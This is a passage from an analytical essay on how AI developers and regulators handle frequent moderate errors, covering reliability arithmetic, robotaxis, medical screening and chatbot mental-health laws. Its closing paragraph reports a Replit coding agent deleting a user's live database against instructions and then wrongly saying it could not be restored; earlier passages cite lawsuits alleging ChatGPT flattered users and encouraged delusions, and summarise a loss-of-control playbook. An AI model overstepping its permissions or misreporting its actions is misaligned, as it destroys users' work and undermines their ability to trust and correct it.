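New uses don't necessarily prompt a new assessment either. Google DeepMind repeats its full assessment for a later version of a model if it has meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the case for accepting its risks. Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Neither condition applies if people start using an unchanged model for a much wider range of tasks. Google DeepMind learns from monitoring after release, but for this framework it looks mainly for incidents in the areas of severe risk.

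### Where developers deal with ordinary errors

All three companies acknowledge that smaller harms matter and leave them to other practices. Anthropic refers to its usage policy and its research on societal effects. OpenAI mentions a wider set of safety measures that covers many harms below its bar, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* describes the framework as a complement to Google's other practices.

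| Practice | What prompts action | What is binding |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | A user breaks a rule | Customers accept the rules as a condition of use |
| Behaviour specification | Developers see that a model departs from the intended behaviour | It guides training, with no fixed failure rate that stops a release |
| Staged release | The company decides that a model is ready for more users | Safeguards are compulsory only where a framework or law requires them |
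| Monitoring | The company detects misuse or bad behaviour | Some serious incidents must go to regulators, but most errors need not |

A usage policy can forbid people to plan a fraud, but it doesn't address a wrong answer to a permitted question about a tenancy. A behaviour specification suits open-ended use better, because a general principle, such as admitting uncertainty, can cover situations that nobody listed. Anthropic's plans for models that can automate research include searching its development records for training that conflicts with its specification, which it calls a constitution. That would help detect departures from the intended behaviour, but it wouldn't set a limit on how often a model may give bad advice.

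Staged release and monitoring let developers find unfamiliar failures while fewer people are exposed to them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes isolating models during research, monitoring them closely in internal use, and protecting against misuse and misalignment once the public has access. OpenAI can also forecast fairly ordinary misbehaviour, as it did when it used new models to replay 1.3 million past conversations. It could hold back a model because of such a forecast, but a framework whose threshold is thousands of casualties doesn't require it to.

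The binding triggers therefore mostly concern catastrophic harm. These frameworks set no comparable public threshold for frequent, moderate errors, which supports part of the neglect claim. This doesn't show that developers test for such errors too little, because they have commercial reasons to fix mistakes that annoy their customers.

### Tiers based on expected harm

Capability tests are only one possible basis for a tier. Caputo and colleagues, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative after a meeting of experts, list several weaknesses of these tests. Testers may choose an area where a model is weak and miss a neighbouring one where it is strong. The tests show only the least a model can do, since someone else may get more out of it. They also don't measure how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed.

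Caputo and colleagues would instead estimate the probability and severity of harm, as the nuclear and aviation industries do. In their example, a regulator might accept an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm but not a 95% chance, and a 1% chance of a serious harm but not a 5% chance. The estimate would have to account for the model's abilities, the people using the system, and the world around it. Government AI safety institutes could supply some of this information, because a developer may know little about, say, the skills of terrorist groups.

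They consider cyberattacks a good place to start because security specialists already have figures on past attacks, and minor AI-assisted attacks will probably come before major ones. For harms that nobody can estimate well, they recommend tiers based on scenarios, and capability tests only if scenarios won't work either. Developers would classify a system repeatedly, from before training until after release.

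In principle, this proposal comes closest to counting both stakes and scenario diversity. A system that often fails in unfamiliar situations would have a higher expected harm, and reclassifying it after release could account for new uses. But its example needs a fixed unit of use, because a popular chatbot is almost certain to cause some harm in a year and would exceed the 95% limit even if that harm were trivial.

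Caputo and colleagues also accept that mapping every harmful scenario for a general-purpose system may be impossible, and they suggest choosing a representative set. That makes the work manageable, but a regulator would still need an estimate for everything outside the set, which Kaplan and Garrick categorize as "other".

### Grading the deployment context

Another approach is to grade where a system works and what power it has there. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose this in a "playbook" for preventing loss of control, where people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. They focus on context because researchers still don't understand well how a model's abilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control.

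They first ask whether a deployment is high-stakes and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. Their examples of high-stakes deployments include critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. Next they examine the system's affordances, which are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as an internet connection or control of a machine. Finally they examine its permissions, which determine what it may do with those affordances. For example, an assistant with access to a company's email might be allowed to read messages but not send them.

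Stix and colleagues propose that the deployer ask whether the task requires each affordance and work through every action that affordance makes possible. They then apply the principle of least privilege from computer security, which means giving a system only the permissions its task requires.

Grading affordances separates deployments that a capability threshold would treat alike, such as two companies using the same model with very different permissions. But affordances describe what a system can do, not the diversity of scenarios it encounters. A chatbot that only writes text has few affordances but may get any kind of request. Software that controls a power station's emergency valves can do enormous damage, even though it may receive only a few kinds of signal.

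The two do overlap for AI agents. An agent that can browse the web will encounter far more varied material than one that can only open one database. Limiting permissions can also reduce harm in unforeseen situations. If an assistant can't send money, an unfamiliar request won't lead it to empty an account. Limiting permissions helps less with a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because the user carries out the harmful action.

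Stix and colleagues grade outcomes by severity and by persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. Their mildest category, "deviation", covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are relatively easy to contain. Most errors by an open-ended chatbot would resemble this category, if they involved a loss of control at all. Stix and colleagues designed their playbook for more serious events, and they don't estimate how likely any of them are.

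### Can developers justify leaving variety out?

The best defence of the developers' approach is that nobody can correct a catastrophe afterwards. A company whose model gives wrong answers about tenancies can learn from them, retrain the model and compensate the people affected, but it can't use trial and error with pandemics. OpenAI similarly notes that past deployments are useful evidence about existing risks, but that new kinds of severe harm may need safeguards before they first occur. It also defends its high bar as a way to ensure that the gravest risks get enough attention.

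That justifies putting catastrophic harm first and spending heavily to prevent it, even if it is unlikely. But a company can keep separate lists of triggers for catastrophes and frequent errors, so the defence doesn't justify having no threshold for moderate harms. It also assumes that people notice moderate harms, and chatbot users may not.

Developers can also argue that grading every use is impractical. A single model may power a chatbot, a coding assistant and thousands of products that other companies build. The model's developer can't inspect each product, and many will change after release. A capability test is more practical because the developer can run it once and apply the result everywhere.

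Generality is also a property of the model, which weakens this argument. Without inspecting any customer's product, a developer can test how many distinct tasks a model performs competently. The EU already uses this breadth to decide which models count as general-purpose. A developer could use it too, by requiring every broadly capable model to pass tests on a wide sample of ordinary requests before release.

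But a generality grade would do little to rank deployments. The leading models are all very general, so they would all get much the same grade. A chatbot and a meter reader built on one of these models would also get much the same grade, as under the EU's rules for models. Telling them apart requires looking at actual or intended use. The developer can do that for its own chatbot because it has the conversations, and the company that builds the meter reader knows what its cameras will photograph.

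## Does the danger of a task predict how hard it is for AI?

Grading tasks by danger would still direct scrutiny to the hardest ones if the dangerous tasks were usually the hardest. Driving seems to fit, since its failures can kill and engineers spent decades trying to automate it, but people disagree over whether danger caused the delay.

### Two explanations of the delay

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, explained in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why self-driving cars have taken longer than he expected. A Carnegie Mellon University truck was driving itself on roads in 1986, and Karpathy thought the technology was nearly ready after a faultless ride in about 2014 in a car from the project that became Waymo. He now attributes the delay to the gap between a demonstration and a product, which he says is especially wide where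 "the cost of failure is too high". A demonstration may work 90% of the time, while a product may need to work 99% or 99.9% of the time, or more. Karpathy calls adding each nine to the reliability figure a "march of nines". He thinks each nine takes about as much work as the last, and estimates that his team got through two or three in five years.

Patel suggested to him that much of the time went instead into giving cars reliable perception and enough common sense to handle scenes slightly unlike their training. A person needs no special training to understand somebody waving traffic down the road. If Patel's explanation is right, the variety of roads explains the delay better than the danger does. The delay also might not recur in other fields, because today's general-purpose models already have much of that understanding. Using AI in a new field would then be like taking a working self-driving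 car to another city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

Karpathy agreed that general models generalise better, but he wasn't sure how much they can do without further work, because they still make mistakes and have many gaps. He added that software engineering is in some ways harder than driving, and that driving is only one of thousands of things people do. His reply is also about variety, so the two explanations aren't mutually exclusive.

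If danger alone caused the delay in automating driving, a deadly but repetitive task should have taken about as long to automate, whereas if variety alone caused it, a varied but harmless task should have taken about that long.

### How stakes and diversity combine

Stakes and scenario diversity can both matter by acting on different parts of the work. Let h be the expected harm per use that people will accept, and s the severity of a failure. The system is good enough once its failure rate falls to h/s, so the number of nines it needs is

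N = log₁₀(s / h)

If failures are ten times as severe, the system needs one more nine of reliability. If each nine takes an amount of work w, then N nines take w × N. Stakes determine N, and scenario diversity raises w because developers have more kinds of failure to find and fix.

In this invented example, people accept an expected harm of 0.01 per use. A mild failure has a severity of 1, so a task that risks one requires two nines of reliability (99%). A grave failure has a severity of 1,000, so a task that risks one requires five nines (99.999%). Each nine takes one month to achieve in the narrow task and twelve months in the open-ended one.

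| | Mild failures | Grave failures |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | 2 months | 5 months |
| **Open-ended** | 24 months | 60 months |

The open-ended task with mild failures takes nearly five times as long as the narrow one with grave failures. Driving belongs in the bottom right, where both explanations apply.

Diversity can change w by much more than a factor of twelve. In the earlier example of a system that fails in 2% of uses, cutting the failure rate to 0.2% takes 18 repairs if there are 20 equally common kinds of failure, and 900,000 if there are a million.

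Karpathy's rule that every nine takes the same work also depends on how failures are distributed. Suppose each kind of failure is half as common as the one before it. Three or four repairs then remove about 90% of the remaining failures, so every nine takes the same work. But if the second kind is a quarter as common as the first, the third a ninth as common and so on, the failure rate is inversely proportional to the number of repairs, and each nine takes about ten times as many repairs as the last. This is the long-tail problem again, and Karpathy's rule is the optimistic case unless one repair fixes many kinds of failure at once.

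Proving reliability gets more expensive in either case. By the 3/n rule, each additional nine takes ten times as many clean tests to demonstrate.

### Narrow and dangerous: trains, landings and scans

Lille, in northern France, has run driverless metro trains since 1983. A train can kill people as easily as a car can, but it runs on an enclosed track, like an airport shuttle, and platform doors keep passengers off the track.

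An airliner carrying passengers first touched down automatically in 1965. British regulators wanted no more than one fatal accident in 10 million automatic landings, or seven nines of reliability. Proving this by flying alone would have taken about 30 million landings without a fatal accident. Engineers instead duplicated critical equipment, analysed how each part could fail, and simulated the approach in different winds. They could do this because every landing followed a radio beam to a known runway, within stated wind limits, and the crew could climb away and try again.

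Driving took decades longer to automate than trains or landings, so danger alone can't explain the delay. Trains and landings also had advantages besides low diversity, such as trained staff and expensive equipment on the ground. But a railway can afford those things partly because it needs them only along one line.

Medical screening offers better measurements. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, which is the standard method, or with AI support. The AI rated the risk of each scan, so that one radiologist could read most of them and two could read the riskiest. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published the final analysis in January. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, brings together results from the trial's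 three reports:

| | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group also had 44% less reading to do. The second row matters because finding more cancers would be less useful if screening also missed more. The trial met its goal of showing that AI support was no worse on this measure, but the difference is too small to show that it was better. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

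People still read every scan in MASAI, but an autonomous system for detecting diabetic eye disease, which can blind people, has been tested with no specialist checking its answers. In the trial, which Sánchez describes, the system screened 900 patients, caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of healthy patients. It met the targets that the US Food and Drug Administration had agreed to, even though its sensitivity was below one nine (90%) and it missed about one case in eight.

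These results expose a weakness in Karpathy's explanation, because the reliability an AI needs depends on how well people already do the job as well as on how bad a failure is. Driving needed so many nines partly because people are good at it. In the areas where Waymo drives, Waymo puts the human rate at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about one in every 53,000 trips of five miles. In MASAI's standard group, a cancer appeared between screenings for about one woman in 570, and some of those cancers may have been too small to see when she was screened. To match people, an AI driver would need a failure rate about 90 times lower than an AI radiologist would, although a missed cancer can be worse than most crashes.

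Medicine also allows a comparison between narrow and varied tasks with broadly similar stakes. AI support helped with bounded detection tasks such as reading mammograms, and in one trial of colonoscopy it raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 by itself scored 92%, so the obstacle seems to have been how the doctors used its advice rather than the variety of cases. The trial also used written case summaries in which, unlike with a real patient, somebody had already picked out the relevant facts.

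### Open-ended and mostly harmless: housework

Housework is the clearest example of a varied, mostly harmless task that has stayed hard for AI. Robot vacuum cleaners have been on sale for more than twenty years, but they do only one job, on flat floors, where missing a corner matters little. A robot that can tidy, cook and fold laundry in an unfamiliar home is much harder to build. When the company 1X began taking orders for a humanoid household robot in October 2025, it planned to have staff steer the robot remotely through chores it couldn't yet do.

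A broken plate does far less harm than a car crash, so danger can't explain most of this delay. Variety explains part of it, since every kitchen has different cupboards and people leave things in different places. But a household robot also needs good hands and a sense of touch, and folding one particular towel is hard even in a laboratory. The robot must also be cheap enough for a family to buy. Housework therefore shows that a task can be difficult without being dangerous, but we can't tell from it how much of the difficulty comes from variety and how much from handling objects.

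Chatbots, unlike household robots, don't need hands. They deal with at least as much variety, yet hundreds of millions of people adopted them while they still made frequent mistakes. In the formula, w was large but N was small. A company can release such a product after one or two nines, so a quick release is little evidence of how many kinds of failure remain.

### Open-ended and dangerous: robotaxis

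Waymo's taxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and an even better record on the worst crashes. Waymo reported that, through June 2026, its taxis had 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million driverless miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers, a 95% reduction based on unrounded rates. The figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault, and Waymo adjusted the human rates to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

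An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's robotaxis crashed less often than human drivers. They had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million autonomous miles, compared with 4.06 per million for people, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

The company reached this record one area at a time. It offered rides in five cities when CBS News reported its plan to open in San Diego in mid-2026, and in 15 by November, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Each expansion goes through closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. In California, a company must also get approval from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before it enlarges its service area, according to the state's utilities regulator (CPUC, 2026). Analysts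 caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

The results by city support Patel's analogy of moving to a new city. Human drivers' injury crash rates vary more than threefold across the five cities in Waymo's comparison, but Waymo's rates stay between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles. If the cars depended on habits specific to one city, their rates should vary more.

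Self-driving cars can be deployed in a new city sooner than reliable evidence of their safety there can be gathered. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but had driven only 8.6 million miles there. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. In Los Angeles, 67 million miles without such a crash give an upper bound of 0.045, well below the human rate of 0.15. A regulator in Atlanta has to rely on evidence from other places, which is reasonable to the extent that the same situations arise in Atlanta.

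Unusual scenes have caused more trouble. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026 over construction zones. Waymo's recall report in June described more than a dozen cars entering closed freeway work zones. The rides resumed later in the year, but on 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active closure near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

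The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped its freeway rides everywhere. Nobody was hurt in the Burlingame closure. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo has since recalled all 4,488 of its cars for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. The second fault is a problem for Patel's rival explanation, because Patel's example of ordinary common sense was a person waving traffic along.

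School buses have been a similar problem. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped buses with flashing red lights. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the repair on 6 November 2026. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents came after the date when Waymo considered its repair complete. The repair may still have helped, because the cars have driven many more miles since then.

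Any list of road situations would include roadworks and school buses. Repairs seem to fail because each of these situations varies so much. One closure may have cones and a lit arrow, while another has a parked truck and a worker with a flag. A developer can mark "construction zones" as done and still have most of the work left.

Karpathy's explanation also fits freeways better than the other one. Freeways have no cyclists and few pedestrians, so their ordinary traffic is less varied than a city's. Waymo nevertheless carried passengers on city streets for years before it opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. If diversity alone made driving hard, freeways should have come first. Crashes at high speed are more severe, and a car can't safely stop in a fast lane when its software can't handle a situation. The human crash rates Waymo compares itself with leave out freeways, so its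 excellent overall record is little evidence of how safe it is on the roads where California banned it.

### What current models do when a question changes

General-purpose models now handle a great deal of variety, but less consistently than a single test suggests. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models easy tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The tasks form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill.

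The five best models gave correct answers 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. To pass a family of four questions, a model had to answer each question correctly four times. On this stricter measure, the average fell to 85.8%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on families.

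Much of this drop comes from small error rates compounding over 16 tries. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would pass only about 61% of families. The top models did better than that because they tend to get the same questions wrong repeatedly.

Among the 12 best models, a model that made any mistake in a family usually did so on just one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly every time. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, although Kelly and colleagues had checked that it required the same reasoning as the other three. As with the rewordings that Angell and colleagues tried, a list of kinds of scenario drawn up by people can understate the diversity that a model faces.

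People are also poor judges of which tasks will be hard for a model. Across 19 categories, the ones that people found easier tended to be harder for models, with a correlation of −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people find easy, and visual errors made up 73% of their wrong answers. These failures occur even when nothing is at stake, such as when the task is to count steaming mugs.

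Models fail more often on the exam than in ordinary use, because it includes only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong. A single person answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, so the best models did at least as well on single tries. Consistency is also improving quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 49.7% of families, and its successor, Fable 5.2, passed 73.7%. Letting models reason for longer helps with text and arithmetic, but much less with vision.

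The exam asks one question at a time, whereas an AI agent takes many steps and may use outside tools. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures agents in four ways:

- *Consistency* is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
- *Robustness* is how much of its accuracy it keeps when conditions change, such as when a tool breaks.
- *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence separates its successes from its failures.
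- *Safety* is how often it breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are.

If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency score is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores zero. An agent that always fails scores 1, because its users know what to expect, so a high consistency score is worth little unless the agent is also accurate.

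Safety is scored separately for frequency and severity. The frequency score is the share of tasks with no violation. The severity score gives each task with a violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, according to its worst violation, and subtracts the average of these weights from 1. If an agent breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, and half of those cases are minor and half are grave, it scores 0.99 for frequency but only 0.375 for severity. Robustness is the measure closest to scenario diversity, but it covers only the changes the testers thought to make.

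The study, from February 2026, tested 14 models on two sets of tasks and found that big gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. The latest models are much more consistent on Humanity's First Exam, which suggests that the gap may have narrowed since then, at least for simple questions.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. It also warns that agents' rankings can change with the sample of tasks and the mix of difficulty levels. A higher-ranked agent may only be better suited to the tasks in that test, so a company choosing an agent for open-ended work can't rely on rankings from a narrow test.

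### A narrow system in changed conditions

A task with few inputs can still be hard. Many American hospitals used a model from the medical records software company Epic to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model did one job with standard hospital data, so it was about as narrow as medical software gets. In 2021, researchers in Michigan published an independent test of the model on their own hospital's patients. Sánchez reports that its area under the curve was 0.63, which means that if one patient with sepsis and one without were picked at random, the model would give the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

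Routine use hadn't exposed the problem, because a doctor can notice one absurd warning, but it takes a study of many patients to see that a model's scores have little to do with who falls ill. The check doesn't show why it did so badly. Conditions in Michigan may have differed from those where Epic developed the model, or the original tests may have been too easy.

An earlier episode at the same hospital is a clearer case of changed conditions. Staff turned the model off in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients, though not the form of the data, and the model was giving spurious warnings. Diversity can therefore increase in a deployment that looked narrow when it began, and anyone who grades it only once will miss the change.

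### How far the three go together

The danger of a task is a poor guide to how often a system will fail at it. Danger does predict how much reliability people will demand, though they also consider how well humans already do the job. Engineers mastered automatic landing early, even though failures are deadly. Leading models still misread pictures of coffee mugs, a mistake that harms nobody.

Among systems already in use, those that do more dangerous tasks may even fail less often. Engineers simplify dangerous tasks, for example by adding platform doors or setting wind limits, and keep working until failures are rare enough. If they can't achieve that, they don't release the product or a regulator stops them, as California did on its freeways. Harmless products can reach the public with many more faults. A regulator would also be wrong to infer from this that dangerous tasks are easy, because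 systems for the hard ones are still waiting for approval.

Scenario diversity is a better guide to difficulty than danger is, especially the difficulty of finding and fixing rare failures. It explains why driverless metros came before robotaxis and why Waymo's fixes for roadworks didn't hold. But it doesn't explain why freeways came after city streets, and some narrow tasks, such as folding a towel, are also hard. General-purpose models have also weakened the link between diversity and difficulty, because they handle many situations that nobody prepared them for.

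These cases are enough to reject a rule that the most dangerous tasks are the most difficult. But a handful of well-known examples can't show how strongly danger and difficulty are correlated across all tasks. Measuring that would require a representative sample of deployments, with separate ratings for danger and scenario diversity and a record of how often each system fails.

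## How much harm do open-ended, moderate-stakes deployments cause?

Consumer chatbots have no public failure record of that kind, but company data, lawsuits and incident reports give some idea of the harm they might do. People mostly ask chatbots about ordinary things, and EU law usually imposes only transparency duties on ordinary chatbots. But people also write to chatbots when they are thinking about suicide.

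### People in crisis who use ChatGPT

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week. The shares in the table come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts them to numbers of people, using ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time.

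| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* explains that psychosis alters a person's thinking, beliefs and perception, while mania can bring grandiose ideas, extra energy and less need for sleep. Some users show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The total is between 1.2 million people, if the groups overlap completely, and about 3 million, if they don't overlap at all.

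OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, had outside experts review them, and looked for matching conversations in ChatGPT's traffic. Because such conversations are rare, small errors in detection have a large effect. Suppose one user in 1,000 is in crisis, and a detector catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It would flag 0.19% of users, and more than half of those would be false alarms. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases, and warns that its estimates may change significantly. The detector could also miss people in crisis who talk to the chatbot about something else.

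The figures don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition worse. US government surveys find that about one adult in twenty seriously considers suicide in a given year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many such users. Someone may have felt suicidal before opening the app, and the conversation may have helped, harmed or made no difference. To find out, researchers would have to follow similar people who did and didn't use a chatbot and compare their outcomes.

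OpenAI has estimated how often these situations arise (p in the formula for expected harm), but it hasn't published how often ChatGPT fails in them in ordinary use (f), only how much f has changed. An update to its GPT-5 model cut the rate of replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards by an estimated 65% in conversations about suicide and severe mental illness, and by about 80% in conversations about emotional reliance. A cut of 65% could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.035%. If each of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning received one crucial reply a week, a failure rate of 3.5% would mean 42,000 bad replies a week, and a rate of 0.035% would mean 420.

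OpenAI's test scores don't fill this gap. In a test of more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated model met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time, up from 77%. OpenAI chose those conversations because models tend to fail in them, and says the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Clinicians also reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts often differ on which replies are undesirable.

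### Why open-ended use has no fixed stakes

OpenAI found signs of suicidal thinking in about one ChatGPT message in 2,000, and signs of psychosis or mania in about one in 10,000. A regulator who read 1,000 random messages would probably see none of these signs and might conclude that the stakes are moderate, which is true of nearly every message.

The rare messages can still account for most of the expected harm. Suppose a failure has a severity of 1 in an ordinary conversation and 10,000 when the user is suicidal. If the chatbot fails equally often in both, the 0.05% of messages that show signs of suicidality produce about 83% of the expected harm. If its developers make it fail only a tenth as often with suicidal users, that share drops to about 33%.

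The stakes also depend on who is asking. A parent with a feverish child and someone planning an overdose might ask about the maximum dose of a painkiller in identical words. A conversation that begins with homework can later turn to self-harm. An open-ended deployment has no fixed level of stakes, because how much a mistake matters depends on the users and their circumstances.

A provider can't easily limit the stakes by excluding dangerous subjects, either. A system that reads meters from photographs can safely reject any image that doesn't show a meter. But a chatbot's refusal to discuss suicide can be a serious failure, because it may leave a user without a helpline number.

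### What the states allege

Several US states allege that ChatGPT has already failed people in such situations. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office described the suit as the first such case by a state (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on 14 October, and Texas followed on 23 October.

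The eight October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public that its products were safe when they were harmful. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes a wide range of alleged harms. The gravest are promoting, assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence. The states also accuse OpenAI's models of giving dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice, and of encouraging delusions. They say OpenAI made its models flattering and human-like to make users dependent, and collected children's data without proper consent.

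Texas wants a court to bar minors from ChatGPT and to make OpenAI get a court-appointed expert's approval for new models, as Smalley (2026) reports in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*. The state is also seeking up to $10,000 per violation.

In response to the eight states, OpenAI said that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also said it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with stronger protections around subjects such as suicide. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate that version. But the watchdog group Common Sense Media said in October that some of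 the new protections don't work as intended.

The states still have to prove their claims in court. Even if they do, the cases won't show how often ChatGPT causes harm, because lawyers pick the most serious examples. A state might also win by showing that OpenAI misled consumers, without proving how many people ChatGPT hurt.

### Laws on companion chatbots

Some legislators acted before the states sued. California's governor signed the legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) two weeks before OpenAI published its estimates. The law covers "companion chatbots", which give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Its coverage therefore depends on what a chatbot can do, whereas the EU's list of high-risk uses depends on what the provider intends. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims warns in *California companion chatbot bill* that the law may cover some chatbots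 not designed purely for social use.

The company that operates such a chatbot must:

- tell users that it is artificial, if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they aren't talking to a person
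- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors or telling them to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

Anyone who suffers an injury because a company broke the law can sue for the actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The exceptions in the California law take some account of scenario diversity. A bot that a company uses only for customer service is exempt. A video game bot is also exempt if it can talk only about the game and can't discuss subjects such as mental health or self-harm. A game character without those limits could be covered, even if most players ask it only about the game. The Legislature has in effect exempted some narrow bots because they are unlikely to become companions to someone in crisis.

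From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. These counts will give some indication of how often crises arise, but they exclude crises the chatbot failed to detect. A company whose chatbot missed half of all crises could report fewer referrals than one whose chatbot caught nearly all of them. A regulator would need a sample of conversations to tell which chatbot missed more.

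By September 2026, twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws, which Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compare in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. Those of New York, California and Hawaii were in effect, and the other nine begin in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the user is talking to AI and to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Beyond that, they differ:

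- Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for business and other narrow uses.
- Connecticut forbids companies to offer minors a bot if they could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions.
- Oregon requires companies to use clinical best practice when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral.
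- Colorado restricts bots from presenting themselves as licensed professionals, including health care providers, dietitians and attorneys.

Connecticut's rule is especially demanding for an open-ended product, because showing that no conversation could lead a bot to behave badly is much harder than showing that it usually behaves well.

California went further in September 2026 with a law named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. His family alleges that ChatGPT guided him to take his own life. The law, which OpenAI supported, limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires safety plans. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the company must alert the user's parents, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

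More such laws may follow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states this year. But technology companies are lobbying for wording that would exempt some of their main products, according to OPB's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026).

These laws weaken the neglect claim, at least for suicide and self-harm. But they mainly cover dangers legislators already know about. Even under the laws that extend the crisis protocols to violence or eating disorders, a chatbot could follow every protocol and still give bad advice about chest pain or an eviction notice.

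### Agents that can change files and accounts

An AI agent can do damage directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does harm only if the user acts on it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software companies, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent not to change anything without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told him, wrongly, that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin recovered it with Replit's rollback feature. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones.

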